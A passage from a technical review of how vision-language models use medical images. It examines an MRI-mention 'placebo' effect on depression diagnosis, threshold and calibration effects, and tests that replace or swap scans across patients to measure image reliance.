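The MRI mention is identical for every patient, so it can't indicate who is ill. In the first two conditions, only the record differs from person to person, so the information that let Qwen2.5-VL-3B separate so many more depressed patients from healthy people must already have been in the record. Those records are informative enough that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest model in the study, classified 87% of the people correctly from the record alone, compared with the 62% that Winter and colleagues reached.

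Mentioning the scan raised the average probability that the smaller model gave to depression, in both patients and healthy controls. Vu and Balloccu interpret this as priming, in which an earlier cue sways a later judgment, because a response to real diagnostic evidence should not raise the probability for healthy people. A closely related interpretation is that the mention lowered the decision threshold. The model in effect answers "depression" when the probability exceeds 50%. If every probability rises, more people exceed 50% and get that answer, as they would if the threshold were lowered instead.

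A lower cut-off can raise F1 enormously without any improvement in the model's ability to tell people apart. Suppose that a model ranks 100 people by how likely they are to be depressed, and that 40 of them are ill and 60 healthy. With a strict cut-off, only the top five get the diagnosis, of whom four are ill and one is healthy. The model misses the other 36 ill people, so F1 is low:

F1 = (2 × 4) / (2 × 4 + 36 + 1) = 8/45 ≈ 0.18

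Now move the cut-off down the same list until 47 people get the diagnosis, 32 of them ill and 15 healthy:

F1 = (2 × 32) / (2 × 32 + 8 + 15) = 64/87 ≈ 0.74

The ranking is unchanged. Accuracy also rises, from 63% to 77%, and balanced accuracy rises from 54% to 77.5%, so one could not tell from either measure that only the cut-off had moved.

The example is close to what happened. The published precision and recall allow a reader to work out roughly how many people Qwen2.5-VL-3B called depressed in each condition on FOR2107:

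| Input | Depressed patients identified, of 701 | Healthy people called depressed, of 1,071 | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 58 | 0 | 54% | 0.153 |
| MRI mention | 437 | 62 | 78% | 0.728 |
| Mention, scan plot | 389 | 54 | 75% | 0.680 |
| Mention, scan plot, measurements | 592 | 343 | 76% | 0.723 |
| Mention, unrelated picture, measurements | 563 | 282 | 77% | 0.728 |

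With the record alone, the model very rarely diagnosed depression, but it was right each time it did. The mention made it diagnose depression far more often. The table also shows that F1 can stay the same when false alarms rise sharply. It is 0.728 both for the mention alone and for the unrelated picture with measurements, yet false alarms are more than four times as common in the second case. Most of that increase seems to come from the regional measurements. When Vu and Balloccu added them to the scan plot, the share of healthy people the model called depressed rose from 5% to 32%, on the basis of brain volumes that are very weak evidence about depression.

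If mentioning the scan only changes a model's cut-off for a positive diagnosis, positive diagnoses must become more frequent among both the ill and the healthy, or less frequent among both. The figures for the first two conditions fit this prediction in all 24 comparisons (12 models on two cohorts). Mentioning the scan made positive diagnoses more common in both groups in 20 comparisons and less common in both in the other four.

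Vu and Balloccu's own mathematical account of the effect points the same way. They approximate the probability of depression for a patient x, given a phrase p in the prompt, as

P(depression | x, p) = σ(b(x) + a · s(p))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term b(x) is the model's score for the patient from the record alone, s(p) measures how closely the phrase's effect inside the network resembles that of the original MRI mention, and a is the model's sensitivity to it. Only b(x) depends on the patient, so the phrase adds the same amount to every patient's score. Because σ is an increasing function, the order of the patients stays the same. If this approximation were exact, the mention would only move the threshold.

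None of this proves that the ranking was unchanged. A model that used the record better could also diagnose more people in both groups. The AUROC would distinguish these explanations, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks people and not on any cut-off. It could be calculated from the probabilities that Vu and Balloccu extracted for each patient from their two main models. If it were the same with and without the mention, the mention only moved the threshold, whereas a higher AUROC with the mention would mean that it also improved the model's use of the record. A cruder check is to choose the best cut-off for the record-only condition on some of the patients and apply it to the rest. If F1 then came close to 0.73, the mention would have added nothing that adjusting the cut-off could not.

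A change of threshold probably doesn't explain everything. When Ministral-3-3B received the scan plot as well as the mention, the number of depressed patients it identified rose from about 252 to 440, while false alarms fell from about 98 to 77. Moving a threshold along a fixed ranking of patients can't raise one count and lower the other, so adding the plot must have changed the ranking.

Vu and Balloccu's main conclusion still holds under the threshold reading, since a model can't gain diagnostic evidence from a scan it never received. But on this reading, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rise in accuracy from 64% to 82% was real and came from the questionnaires. The danger for a clinic is that a person could be diagnosed with depression because somebody wrote that an MRI was available, when the same answers would not otherwise have led to that diagnosis.

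Always answering "depression" would give an F1 of about 0.57 on this cohort. Both small models scored far below that with the record alone. After the MRI mention, Ministral-3-3B's score rose to 0.480, more than seven times its original score but still below what it would have got by always answering "depression".

### What the confidence scores add

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80%. Vu and Balloccu took the probability of the first token of each category, rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one, and sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in these bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

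For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on FOR2107, this error fell from 0.376 with the record alone to 0.164 with the MRI mention, and to 0.155 with the scan and measurements as well. For Ministral-3-3B, the three figures were 0.361, 0.199 and 0.183. The mention alone accounts for 96% of the improvement in the first model and 91% in the second. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, followed a similar pattern. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it fell from 0.370 to 0.178 with the mention, then rose slightly to 0.184 with the scan and measurements.

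Vu and Balloccu reasonably argue that the gains therefore do not come from a uniform rise in confidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, however, the calibration figures add little to the accuracy figures. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was wrong on 36% of the people before the mention and 18% after it, close to its calibration errors of 0.376 and 0.164. Most of its improvement in calibration could come from better answers. Ministral-3-3B's confidence must have changed as well, because its calibration error fell by 0.16 while its share of wrong answers fell by only 0.07.

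### Which words have the effect

To find out what about the mention matters, Vu and Balloccu replaced it with various short phrases and measured how each changed the average probability of depression that Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigned. Each phrase concerned MRI, general clinical matters, the model's supposed expertise, the output format or something irrelevant. They also compared each phrase's effect on the network's internal state with that of the original mention, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and −1 for changes in opposite directions.

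The phrase "Brain MRI findings are available" had the highest similarity, 0.43, and raised the probability by 0.02. "Diagnostic results are available", which names no test, also raised it by 0.02. Telling the model that it was an expert clinical psychiatrist lowered the probability by 0.07, and stating that the patient had been assessed for a psychiatric disorder lowered it by 0.11. Vu and Balloccu conclude that the effect depends on announcing a result, with MRI the strongest example, and that clinical authority does not produce it.

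The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. A rise of 0.02 is tiny compared with the effect of the original mention, which raised the share of depressed patients identified from 8% to 62%. The wording seems to matter even within one topic, since "Brain scans have been performed" lowered the probability slightly. The probe used a small sample of patients, all depressed, so it can't show whether a phrase would have changed the probability just as much for healthy people.

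Many harmless phrases also lowered the probability. "You are a helpful assistant" reduced it by 0.08. The weather remark is therefore a poor neutral control. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 from 0.153 to 0.056, when a neutral sentence should have left it roughly unchanged. Measuring the MRI effect against this lower score would give 0.672 instead of 0.575. The weather result does show that not every extra sentence raises the score.

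### The explanations a psychologist rated

Better scores might still have come with better reasoning. A clinical psychologist rated 48 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's explanations for FOR2107 on a scale from 1 to 4. Half came from the record-only condition and half from the condition with the MRI mention, the scan and the measurements. The table gives the average for each group of 12 explanations.

| Input and class | Faithfulness to the input | Clinical accuracy and safety | Diagnostic reasoning |
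|---|---|---|---|
| Record only, control | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Record only, depression | 2.08 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| With scan and measurements, control | 2.79 | 2.63 | 2.96 |
| With scan and measurements, depression | 2.83 | 2.46 | 2.83 |

The explanations improved on all three criteria when the model had the scan and the measurements, but every average stayed below 3. In both conditions, the model added clinical details that were not in the input. Vu and Balloccu treat the ratings as a case study, which seems right given that there was one rater and 12 explanations per group.

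The ratings are weaker evidence about the placebo than the F1 scores, because nobody rated explanations from the mention-only condition. The improvement could therefore come from the mention, the picture or the extra text. The prompt also asked for the category before the explanation, so Qwen2.5-VL-3B's explanation can't have led to its diagnosis. Larger models also referred to MRI in their explanations, even where their F1 hardly changed. A clinician therefore can't be sure that brain findings cited in an explanation played any part in the diagnosis.

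### Training the model to stop citing MRI

Vu and Balloccu then tried to remove the behavior with preference training, which teaches a model to favor one response in a pair over the other. They built 17,202 pairs from the 12 models' answers on OASIS-3. In each pair, the preferred response was a correct answer from the record-only condition, and the rejected response cited MRI findings or brain measurements. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these pairs and tested it on FOR2107, so that familiarity with the training cohort could not help.

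| Input | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.153 | 0.459 |
| MRI mention | 0.728 | 0.496 |
| Mention, scan plot, measurements | 0.728 | 0.477 |

(The score of 0.728 in the last row is 0.723 in Vu and Balloccu's full results.)

The model stopped citing MRI, and its scores when the prompt mentioned MRI fell by about a third. Vu and Balloccu suggest that the training may have suppressed a useful way of reasoning that the mention triggered, or may only have taught the model to avoid certain words, removing a helpful textual signal as a side effect. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the preferred responses were all both correct and free of references to MRI.

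They describe the outcome as a collapse toward chance, which is doubtful because their random baseline of 0.52 is an F1 averaged over both classes, weighted by class size, while the models' scores are F1 for depression only. Answering "depression" at random for 40% of people would score about 0.40 on that measure, and the trained model beat this in all three conditions. An F1 near 0.48 could come from guessing, or from finding a third of the patients with few false alarms, and precision and recall would distinguish the two.

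The training greatly reduced the model's sensitivity to the mention of an MRI. Announcing one raised F1 by 0.575 before training and by 0.037 afterwards. But the trained model did not keep the higher F1 that the mention had produced. This would be unsurprising if the mention had worked by moving the decision threshold, since the training did not particularly favour the threshold that suits FOR2107.

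### Other models and the second cohort

Small models showed the largest gains, but small size alone doesn't predict the effect. When the prompt mentioned MRI, the score of the smallest of the 12 models, Qwen3-VL-2B, fell from 0.546 to 0.281 on FOR2107, and that of LLaVA-OV-1.5-4B fell from 0.663 to 0.592. The two models with 32 billion parameters gained 0.07 to 0.08, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained only 0.016. The models that gained most had diagnosed depression least often without the mention of MRI, so they had the most room to improve. Vu and Balloccu tested no proprietary models and none above 72 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much the leading systems share the problem.

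On OASIS-3, several models did worse after the mention of a scan that was not supplied. InternVL3.5-14B's F1 dropped from 0.773 to 0.584, and its false alarms rose from about 53 to 638 among the 849 people without cognitive decline. Ministral-3-14B diagnosed decline in nearly everyone, and its false alarms rose from 31 to about 758. Its F1 fell only from 0.602 to 0.555, because always answering "cognitive decline" scores 0.53 on this cohort.

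Vu and Balloccu suggest that a prompt developed on FOR2107 transferred badly to another disease. A shift in the threshold for a positive diagnosis can explain both the gains and the losses, because lowering it helps a model that was too strict and harms one whose threshold was already about right.

OASIS-3 is also a weaker choice of placebo. Vu and Balloccu describe both cohorts as lacking a reliable MRI signal for individual patients, but the studies they cite for this are about depression. Shrinkage of the hippocampus is a well-established sign of Alzheimer's disease and is visible on structural MRI. The paper's regional measurements cover only the cerebral cortex, which excludes the hippocampus, but the scan plots could still contain useful evidence. This doesn't affect the comparison between the record alone and the mention, because neither included a scan.

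The results with unrelated pictures should be read with similar care. For most models on FOR2107, F1 differed by less than 0.02 between the patient's scan and the replacement. The two InternVL models scored 0.15 and 0.12 higher with the replacement. Vu and Balloccu do not report the dog photograph and the stylized brain separately, although a model might well mistake the stylized brain for a crude scan. Other researchers have used unrelated pictures as a control in their own right, with clearer choices of image.

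### Building a better placebo

A stronger version of this experiment would first add a comparison sentence that matches the wording of the MRI mention. That mention added 11 words to the prompt's first sentence and listed two kinds of data in brackets. The comparison should add as many words in the same place and also bracket two items, for example by announcing the patient's travel records and listing two equally specific kinds. Otherwise, length, position or apparent detail could explain any difference.

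The announced tests should also vary in plausibility. For depression, a researcher could announce a brain MRI, then a chest radiograph, a dental X-ray, and something with no medical content. If the dental X-ray raised the probability of depression as much as the MRI did, the model would be responding to the announcement of any test. If the effect shrank at each step, it would depend on what the model had learned about each test's relevance. Each test needs several wordings, since two similar phrases about brain scans shifted Qwen2.5-VL-3B's predictions in opposite directions. One wording could state that no MRI was performed, to check whether the word "MRI" is enough to produce the effect.

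If the experiment later supplies the scan results, the modality must be uninformative for the patients being studied. A published figure is a reasonable start, but a conventional classifier trained and tested on the same cohort's scans would directly measure how informative they are. The scans should also be tested together with the patient record, because a scan that is useless alone may still help to interpret other information. If neither test finds a signal, there is no diagnostic reason for a vision-language model to rank the patients differently after receiving the scans.

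## Replacing the scan with an unrelated picture

Withholding the image removes both the picture and its information about the patient. Replacing the scan with an unrelated picture removes only that information and preserves the form of the input. In the tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, adding any picture lengthened a model's input by a fixed number of tokens, 66 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 578 for LLaVA-Med-7B, so a photograph of a cat took up as much of the input as a chest radiograph. The difference between the scores with the real scan and with the replacement is the content effect defined earlier.

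### What each replacement preserves

| Replacement | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey, white or black | The presence of an image | All structure |
| Random noise | Average brightness and contrast, if the researcher matches them | Shapes and textures |
| Shuffled patches of the same scan | Colors, textures and small details | The arrangement of the anatomy |
| Everyday photograph | A natural, recognizable scene | All medical content |
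| Medical image of the wrong type or body part | The look of a medical image | The anatomy or kind of scan that the question is about |

Of the substitute images, those made by shuffling patches of the original retain the most diagnostic information. A cluster of abnormal cells can remain intact inside a single patch, so a model that scores above chance on a shuffled pathology slide may still be using the slide.

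For some measurements, the choice of replacement image hardly matters. *PSF-Med* (2026) compared a white image with random noise and found results within 2% of each other on every metric. But some models respond very differently to different replacements. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) gave models the option "None of the above" and replaced or removed the mammogram. The medical model Lingshu-7B chose that option only when it received an unrelated photograph, not when the image was blank or missing. Testing with only the photograph would have overstated the model's ability to recognize invalid input.

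### A cat in place of a chest radiograph

Lotfinia and colleagues used 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a finding, such as pneumonia, was present in a radiograph. They replaced every radiograph with the same noise image, which matched the real radiographs in brightness and contrast, and then with the same photograph of a cat.

Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B had all passed a separate test of image use that swapped images between patients. Given noise or a picture of a cat instead of the scan, they answered no to every question they didn't decline. They therefore kept only the correct answers that were already no, between 25% and 41% of the total. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, on 840 questions with noise and 1,599 with the cat. Its usual response to the cat was "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

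LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to everything, as it had with the real radiographs, so it kept all of its correct answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered no every time and kept 87% of its correct answers, because it had answered yes to only 8% of the questions with the real radiographs.

Models can respond differently to an unrelated picture than to no picture. When Lotfinia and colleagues sent no image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 30.5% of the questions and kept 64% of its correct answers. With the cat or the noise, it never answered yes. Gemma-4-26B changed in the other direction, declining every question without an image but answering some when it received a picture, even a useless one.

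Each model received only 14 distinct inputs, repeated many times, because every question came with the same picture of a cat and the prompts differed only in the finding they named. Testing with varied photographs would show whether the responses depend on this particular picture.

### Why keeping correct answers is not a measure of image use

Suppose a model answers no whenever it receives the replacement. Then

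share of correct answers kept = correct no answers / (correct yes answers + correct no answers)

where both counts come from the run with the real scans. Nothing in this formula describes how the model reads a scan it does receive, apart from its accuracy on the two kinds of question. The result depends heavily on how many questions of each kind there are.

The table applies the formula to an invented model that is right on 70% of the questions whose correct answer is yes and 60% of those whose correct answer is no. The first row has the same balance of yes and no answers as the 1,852 questions. The last row matches a subset of 452 questions in which every finding is present.

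| Correct answers in the question set | Kept if the model defaults to no | Kept if it defaults to yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,102 yes, 750 no | 37% | 63% |
| 200 yes, 800 no | 77% | 23% |
| 452 yes, 0 no | 0% | 100% |

The model could appear to depend on real scans completely or not at all, even though it uses them in the same way throughout. Accuracy with the replacement picture has the same weakness, as it does whenever a model gives the same answer every time.

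One of the systems is a conventional classifier that receives no text and has a separate output for each finding. It kept 65% of its correct answers when noise replaced the radiographs and 64% when the cat picture did. A system can therefore keep most of its correct answers without relying on the wording of the question.

The answers are also ambiguous. "No" is a true answer when a system is asked whether a photograph of a cat shows pneumonia. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish a system that checks for signs of disease and finds none from one that detects that the picture is not a radiograph.

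The same caution applies to multiple-choice tests. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical examination questions with a blank placeholder. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, and that of three other models fell by between 2.4 and 8.5. The smaller drops amount to between one and five questions. GPT-4o often refused to answer in the Microsoft tests and may have done so here too.

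### Grey and shuffled images

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared several replacements for the image on the same 400 questions, 100 each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three versions of it with further training. Two were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on medical questions without images and the other on questions with images. The third, CORAL, was also rewarded for changing its answer when a similar image with a different correct answer replaced the original.

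Their main measures are:

- Visual Reliance Score = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with the shuffled image
- Blank Drop = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with a grey image
- Image Sensitivity = share of questions with the same answer for the real and the shuffled image
- Visual Benefit Rate = share answered correctly with the real image and incorrectly with no image
- Visual Hallucination Rate = share answered incorrectly with the real image and correctly with the shuffled one

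Despite its name, a high Image Sensitivity here means that the model is insensitive to the image.

The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.565 with the real images, 0.435 with grey ones and 0.438 with shuffled ones. Its Blank Drop, the fall in score with grey images, was 0.130. Its Visual Reliance Score, the fall with shuffled images, was 0.128 when calculated from unrounded scores. Image Sensitivity was 0.518, so the model changed its answer on about 193 of the 400 questions. The Visual Hallucination Rate was 0.140, or 56 questions. Shuffling reduced the number of correct answers by 51 overall, so the model must have lost 107 correct answers and gained 56.

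"Hallucination" is too strong a name for those 56 gains, because lucky guesses with the shuffled image could produce many of them. For all four models, the published Visual Benefit Rate equals accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with no image (for example, 0.565 − 0.345 = 0.220). By the definition above, that could happen only if no model ever answered a question correctly without the image and incorrectly with it, so the column probably reports the net difference in accuracy instead.

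The accuracy figures also allow a direct check of what an empty picture does:

| Model | Real image | Shuffled | Grey | No image | Grey minus no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.8% | 43.5% | 34.5% | +9.0 |
| Trained without images | 56.3% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 47.0% | −2.2 |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% | −8.5 |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 50.8% | +0.2 |

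A grey rectangle contains no medical evidence, yet compared with no image, it raised the original model's accuracy by 9 points and lowered that of the version trained with images by 8.5. With 400 questions, a difference of 2 points could easily be chance, but these two are probably real. For the model trained with images, withholding the image lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which would suggest that it hardly needs images, but replacing the image with grey lowered accuracy by 12.5. Neither figure is the correct measure of how much the model needs images, because an empty picture can itself disturb a model.

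### A chest X-ray in place of an abdominal CT

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) had already published results for the first three of these models in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their averages for real, grey and shuffled images match those in the later paper, but the two papers describe the shuffled condition differently. The later paper describes cutting each image into patches and rearranging them, while *Beyond Accuracy* describes giving the model a random image from the same benchmark. One example in *Beyond Accuracy* contains an intact replacement image, which fits only that paper's description. The shuffled scores above may therefore measure the effect of a wrong medical image rather than scrambled anatomy.

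In that example, the question is "Is the liver normal?" and the original image is an abdominal CT scan. Given this scan, both trained models answered that the liver looked normal. The researchers then replaced the scan with a chest X-ray. The model trained with images wrote that a chest X-ray was the wrong kind of image for the question and that it could not definitively call the liver normal. The model trained without images wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but then described the liver's size and shape as normal.

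The question didn't mention an X-ray, so the model must have identified the type of image from the picture, but this didn't affect its conclusion. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an account for general readers, describes this kind of failure as "sounding right while seeing nothing", which overstates it.

The example is a single case, and the overall figures don't favor the model that handled it well. That model changed its answer on 39.8% of the questions when the image changed, compared with 50.0% for the model trained without images. Zafar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning raised accuracy but weakened the use of images. The figures for VQA-RAD suggest a more favorable reading. Training with images reduced the share of changed answers on that dataset from 43% to 29%, but the accuracy lost with the wrong image rose from 9 to 17 points. If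 the questions were all yes-or-no, every changed answer went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Per 100 questions, the original model would then have lost 26 correct answers and gained 17, and the trained model would have lost 23 and gained 6. Most of the drop in changed answers would therefore have come from cases in which the wrong image had produced the right answer.

On PathVQA, the model trained without images scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones. Zafar and colleagues present this as evidence that relevant images disrupted the patterns it had learned from text. But with 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favor of the wrong images to 5 points in favor of the right ones.

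### Flagging the mismatch, refusing or answering from the text

According to *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), doctors confirm the type of scan, the body part, the view and the orientation before they interpret an image, and do not go on to a diagnosis if a check fails. By this standard, a model that receives a picture of a cat should report that the picture is wrong. An unexplained "no" is dangerous because a doctor could read it as a negative result for a patient whose scan the model never received. A bare refusal is safer, but it does not use the case history. For the young man with sudden chest pain, the most useful response would state that the picture is not a radiograph, mention that the history suggests a pneumothorax, and ask for the right image.

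Ordinary multiple-choice scoring gives no credit for such a response. Nam and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a "None of the above" option. The table shows how often four models chose it when asked for a mammogram's category on BI-RADS, a standard scale radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. The second column averages the results for an unrelated photograph, a blank image and no image.

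| Model | Real mammogram | Replaced or missing mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% |

A refusal rate on unrelated pictures is of little use without the rate on valid images. Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have equally good results in the second column, but Qwen2-VL-7B also rejected most of the real mammograms, so much of its apparent caution was a general tendency to choose the rejection option.

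Most models answer despite an unrelated image when they have no explicit way to reject it. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on ten sets of questions, half of them medical or biomedical. Each question appeared with its own image and with three invalid ones: an unrelated image from the same field, one from another field, and a black image. Under an ordinary prompt, the models answered in 76% to 100% of the cases with an invalid image, or 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, since a quarter had the right image. When the prompt also asked the models to classify the image, the more capable ones rejected many more of the mismatches.

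The best prompt therefore depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Measuring how much of a benchmark score the text can produce requires an answer to every question, so a refusal is missing data. Testing whether a model is safe when a hospital system attaches the wrong file requires a prompt that leaves room for a refusal or a warning. To do both well, the researcher needs two runs, requesting a best guess in one and allowing the model to reject the image in the other, with non-answers reported separately for each.

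### Noticing a wrong picture and reading a right one

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) presents Multi-Med, a benchmark that uses CT and MRI scans, chest radiographs, electrocardiograms and pathology slides. It includes 250 modality-mismatch questions, which pair an ordinary question with an image of an unrelated type, and 250 questions that test ordinary image understanding.

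| Model | Ordinary questions | Modality mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8% | 98.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2% | 86.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 22.8% | 4.4% |

Three models have identical scores on the ordinary questions, but their mismatch scores range from 24% to 86%. Recognizing a mismatch is evidently a separate skill from answering questions about a suitable image, and usually an easier one. Across all ten models, accuracy averaged 64.8% on the mismatch questions and 51.3% on the ordinary ones. Cao and Peng explain that a model only needs to recognize that the image and the question don't belong together, without solving the clinical problem. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, already makes almost no mistakes on the mismatch questions, so they are of little use for comparing newer models.

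In the mammography results, InternVL3-8B rejected 91% of the invalid inputs, but on the real mammograms for which Nam and colleagues could interpret its explanations, it got both the category and the explanation wrong 89% of the time. Always choosing the most common category would have been right for 59.4% of the mammograms. A model can tell an electrocardiogram from a chest radiograph by the coarsest features of the picture and still miss the edge of a partly collapsed lung, which may be a faint line a few pixels wide.

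A model's tendency to report problems can also inflate its mismatch score. In Khan and colleagues' benchmark, models receive a grid of four or nine medical images and must find the one that does not belong, or report that all of them do. Qwen3-VL-8B, which did so well on Multi-Med's mismatches, answered correctly for 68.9% of the grids with an odd image but only 2.9% of those without one. A human expert scored 89.4% and 95.7%, respectively. The tasks differ too much for this to discredit the Multi-Med result, and the model does not reject everything, since it scored 62.8% on ordinary questions. But a mismatch test needs to include valid images and count false alarms against the model.

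This control is most informative when a model fails it. LLaVA-Med-7B gave identical answers for radiographs, noise and a cat, which is strong evidence that the image played no part in its answers to these questions. If a model declines to diagnose the cat, that shows only that it can detect when a picture doesn't contain a chest. Testing whether a model uses the finding in a scan requires a replacement scan that the model would treat as genuine.

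## Swapping in another patient's scan and masking the finding

Substituting another patient's scan is a more demanding test than substituting a photograph of a cat. The scan looks like valid input, so nothing about it should trigger a refusal or a default answer. If the new patient has the opposite diagnosis, the correct answer changes too. A model that reads the scan should then change its answer, whereas a model that relies on the wording of the question should repeat it. Masking is a smaller change that keeps the patient's own scan and blacks out only the area showing the finding.

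### Two replacement scans for every question

Lotfinia and colleagues applied both methods to eight open-weight systems. Five are vision-language models (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). Two are language models that receive only the question (MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B). The last is the conventional classifier, which receives only the image and uses RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on radiographs.

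The 2,548 yes-or-no questions concern chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a research archive from a Boston hospital. For 452 of them, the finding is present and a radiologist has drawn a box around it. Another 1,300 cover 13 findings, each present in 50 radiographs and absent from 50, and 100 ask whether a normal radiograph shows any acute abnormality. The remaining 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the radiograph correctly. A sentence has no opposite diagnosis, so the swap measure uses only the other 1,852 questions.

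For each of these, Lotfinia and colleagues drew two replacement radiographs from other patients. Suppose the question is whether a pneumothorax is present, and the original patient has one. The same-label swap uses a radiograph from another patient with a pneumothorax, and the opposite-label swap uses one from a patient without a pneumothorax. The wording of the question stays the same throughout.

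### How the swap score works

The score, which Lotfinia and colleagues call the swap specificity premium, uses only the questions that a system answered correctly with the original radiographs. It equals O − S, where O is the share of these answers that change under the opposite-label swap and S is the share that change under the same-label swap.

The subtraction is necessary because O alone can't distinguish reading from guessing. A system that tossed a coin for every scan would change half of its answers under either swap, so it would score zero. Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its answers under the opposite-label swap, hardly more than the coin-tosser, but only 22.3% under the same-label swap. Its score is 53.6 − 22.3 = 31.3 points. (Lotfinia and colleagues report 30.9 because they used only the questions Gemma-4-26B answered under all three conditions.) Mistral-Small-4-119B scores 15.0 −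 13.6 = 1.4 points because it changed its answer about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it was reversed.

A system that read every scan perfectly would score 100, because it would change every answer under the opposite-label swap and none under the same-label swap. The table shows why, using a question with two possible answers.

| Original radiograph | Replacement | Correct answer for the replacement | A correct system must |
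|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present, answered yes | Same label | Yes | Keep its answer |
| Finding present, answered yes | Opposite label | No | Change its answer |
| Finding absent, answered no | Same label | No | Keep its answer |
| Finding absent, answered no | Opposite label | Yes | Change its answer |

Every answer that changes under the opposite-label swap is therefore correct for the new scan, and so is every answer that stays the same under the same-label swap. If there are C questions, then

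O = correct answers on opposite-label replacements / C

1 − S = correct answers on same-label replacements / C

Each question has one replacement with the finding and one without, so the replacements include exactly C scans of each kind. Adding the two lines gives all the correct yes answers divided by C, which is the sensitivity, plus all the correct no answers divided by C, which is the specificity. Therefore

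O − S = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This also equals twice the balanced accuracy on the replacement scans, minus 1, so Gemma-4-26B's 31 points correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 65%, and Mistral-Small-4-119B's 1.4 points to about 51%.

The swap score thus measures a familiar quantity on a specially built set of images. Its advantage is that a model can't raise its score from the question's wording alone, however unbalanced the original benchmark is. The text-only model MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on the 452 questions in which every finding is present by mostly answering yes. Its swap score is zero, as it would be for any system whose answer to a question doesn't change with the image.

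### Systems that use the image, ignore it or do neither clearly

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems into three categories by a rule they fixed before running the opposite-label swap. A system uses the image if the 95% confidence interval of its swap score lies entirely above zero. It ignores the image if none of its correct answers change under either swap. They call any other system unstable.

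| System | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Swap score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 | Unstable |
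| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |

The two text-only models were certain to score zero because they don't take images, but LLaVA-Med-7B's zeros are a measured result, since it received every replacement and kept answering yes.

Qwen3-VL-32B easily met the low threshold for using the image. Yet when the scan was swapped for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, the model kept about half of its originally correct answers, all of which were wrong for the new patient. Reporting only that a model "uses the image" would leave out these errors.

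The label "unstable" fits Mistral-Small-4-119B poorly, because the model answered no to more than 91% of the questions with the original radiographs and kept at least 85% of its correct answers under either swap. Its confidence interval, from −1.0 to 3.9, also leaves room for a small real effect, and its probabilities suggest that there is one. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared radiographs with and without the same finding, the model gave a higher probability of yes to the one with the finding 56.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. This difference in probability rarely changed the answer, so a test that scores only the yes-or-no answers can't detect it.

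Every system fell into the same category as before on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs from Stanford, so the categories did not depend on one hospital's data. The four systems that use the image scored between 26.3 and 51.5, and Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 0.8.

### What else changes with the diagnosis

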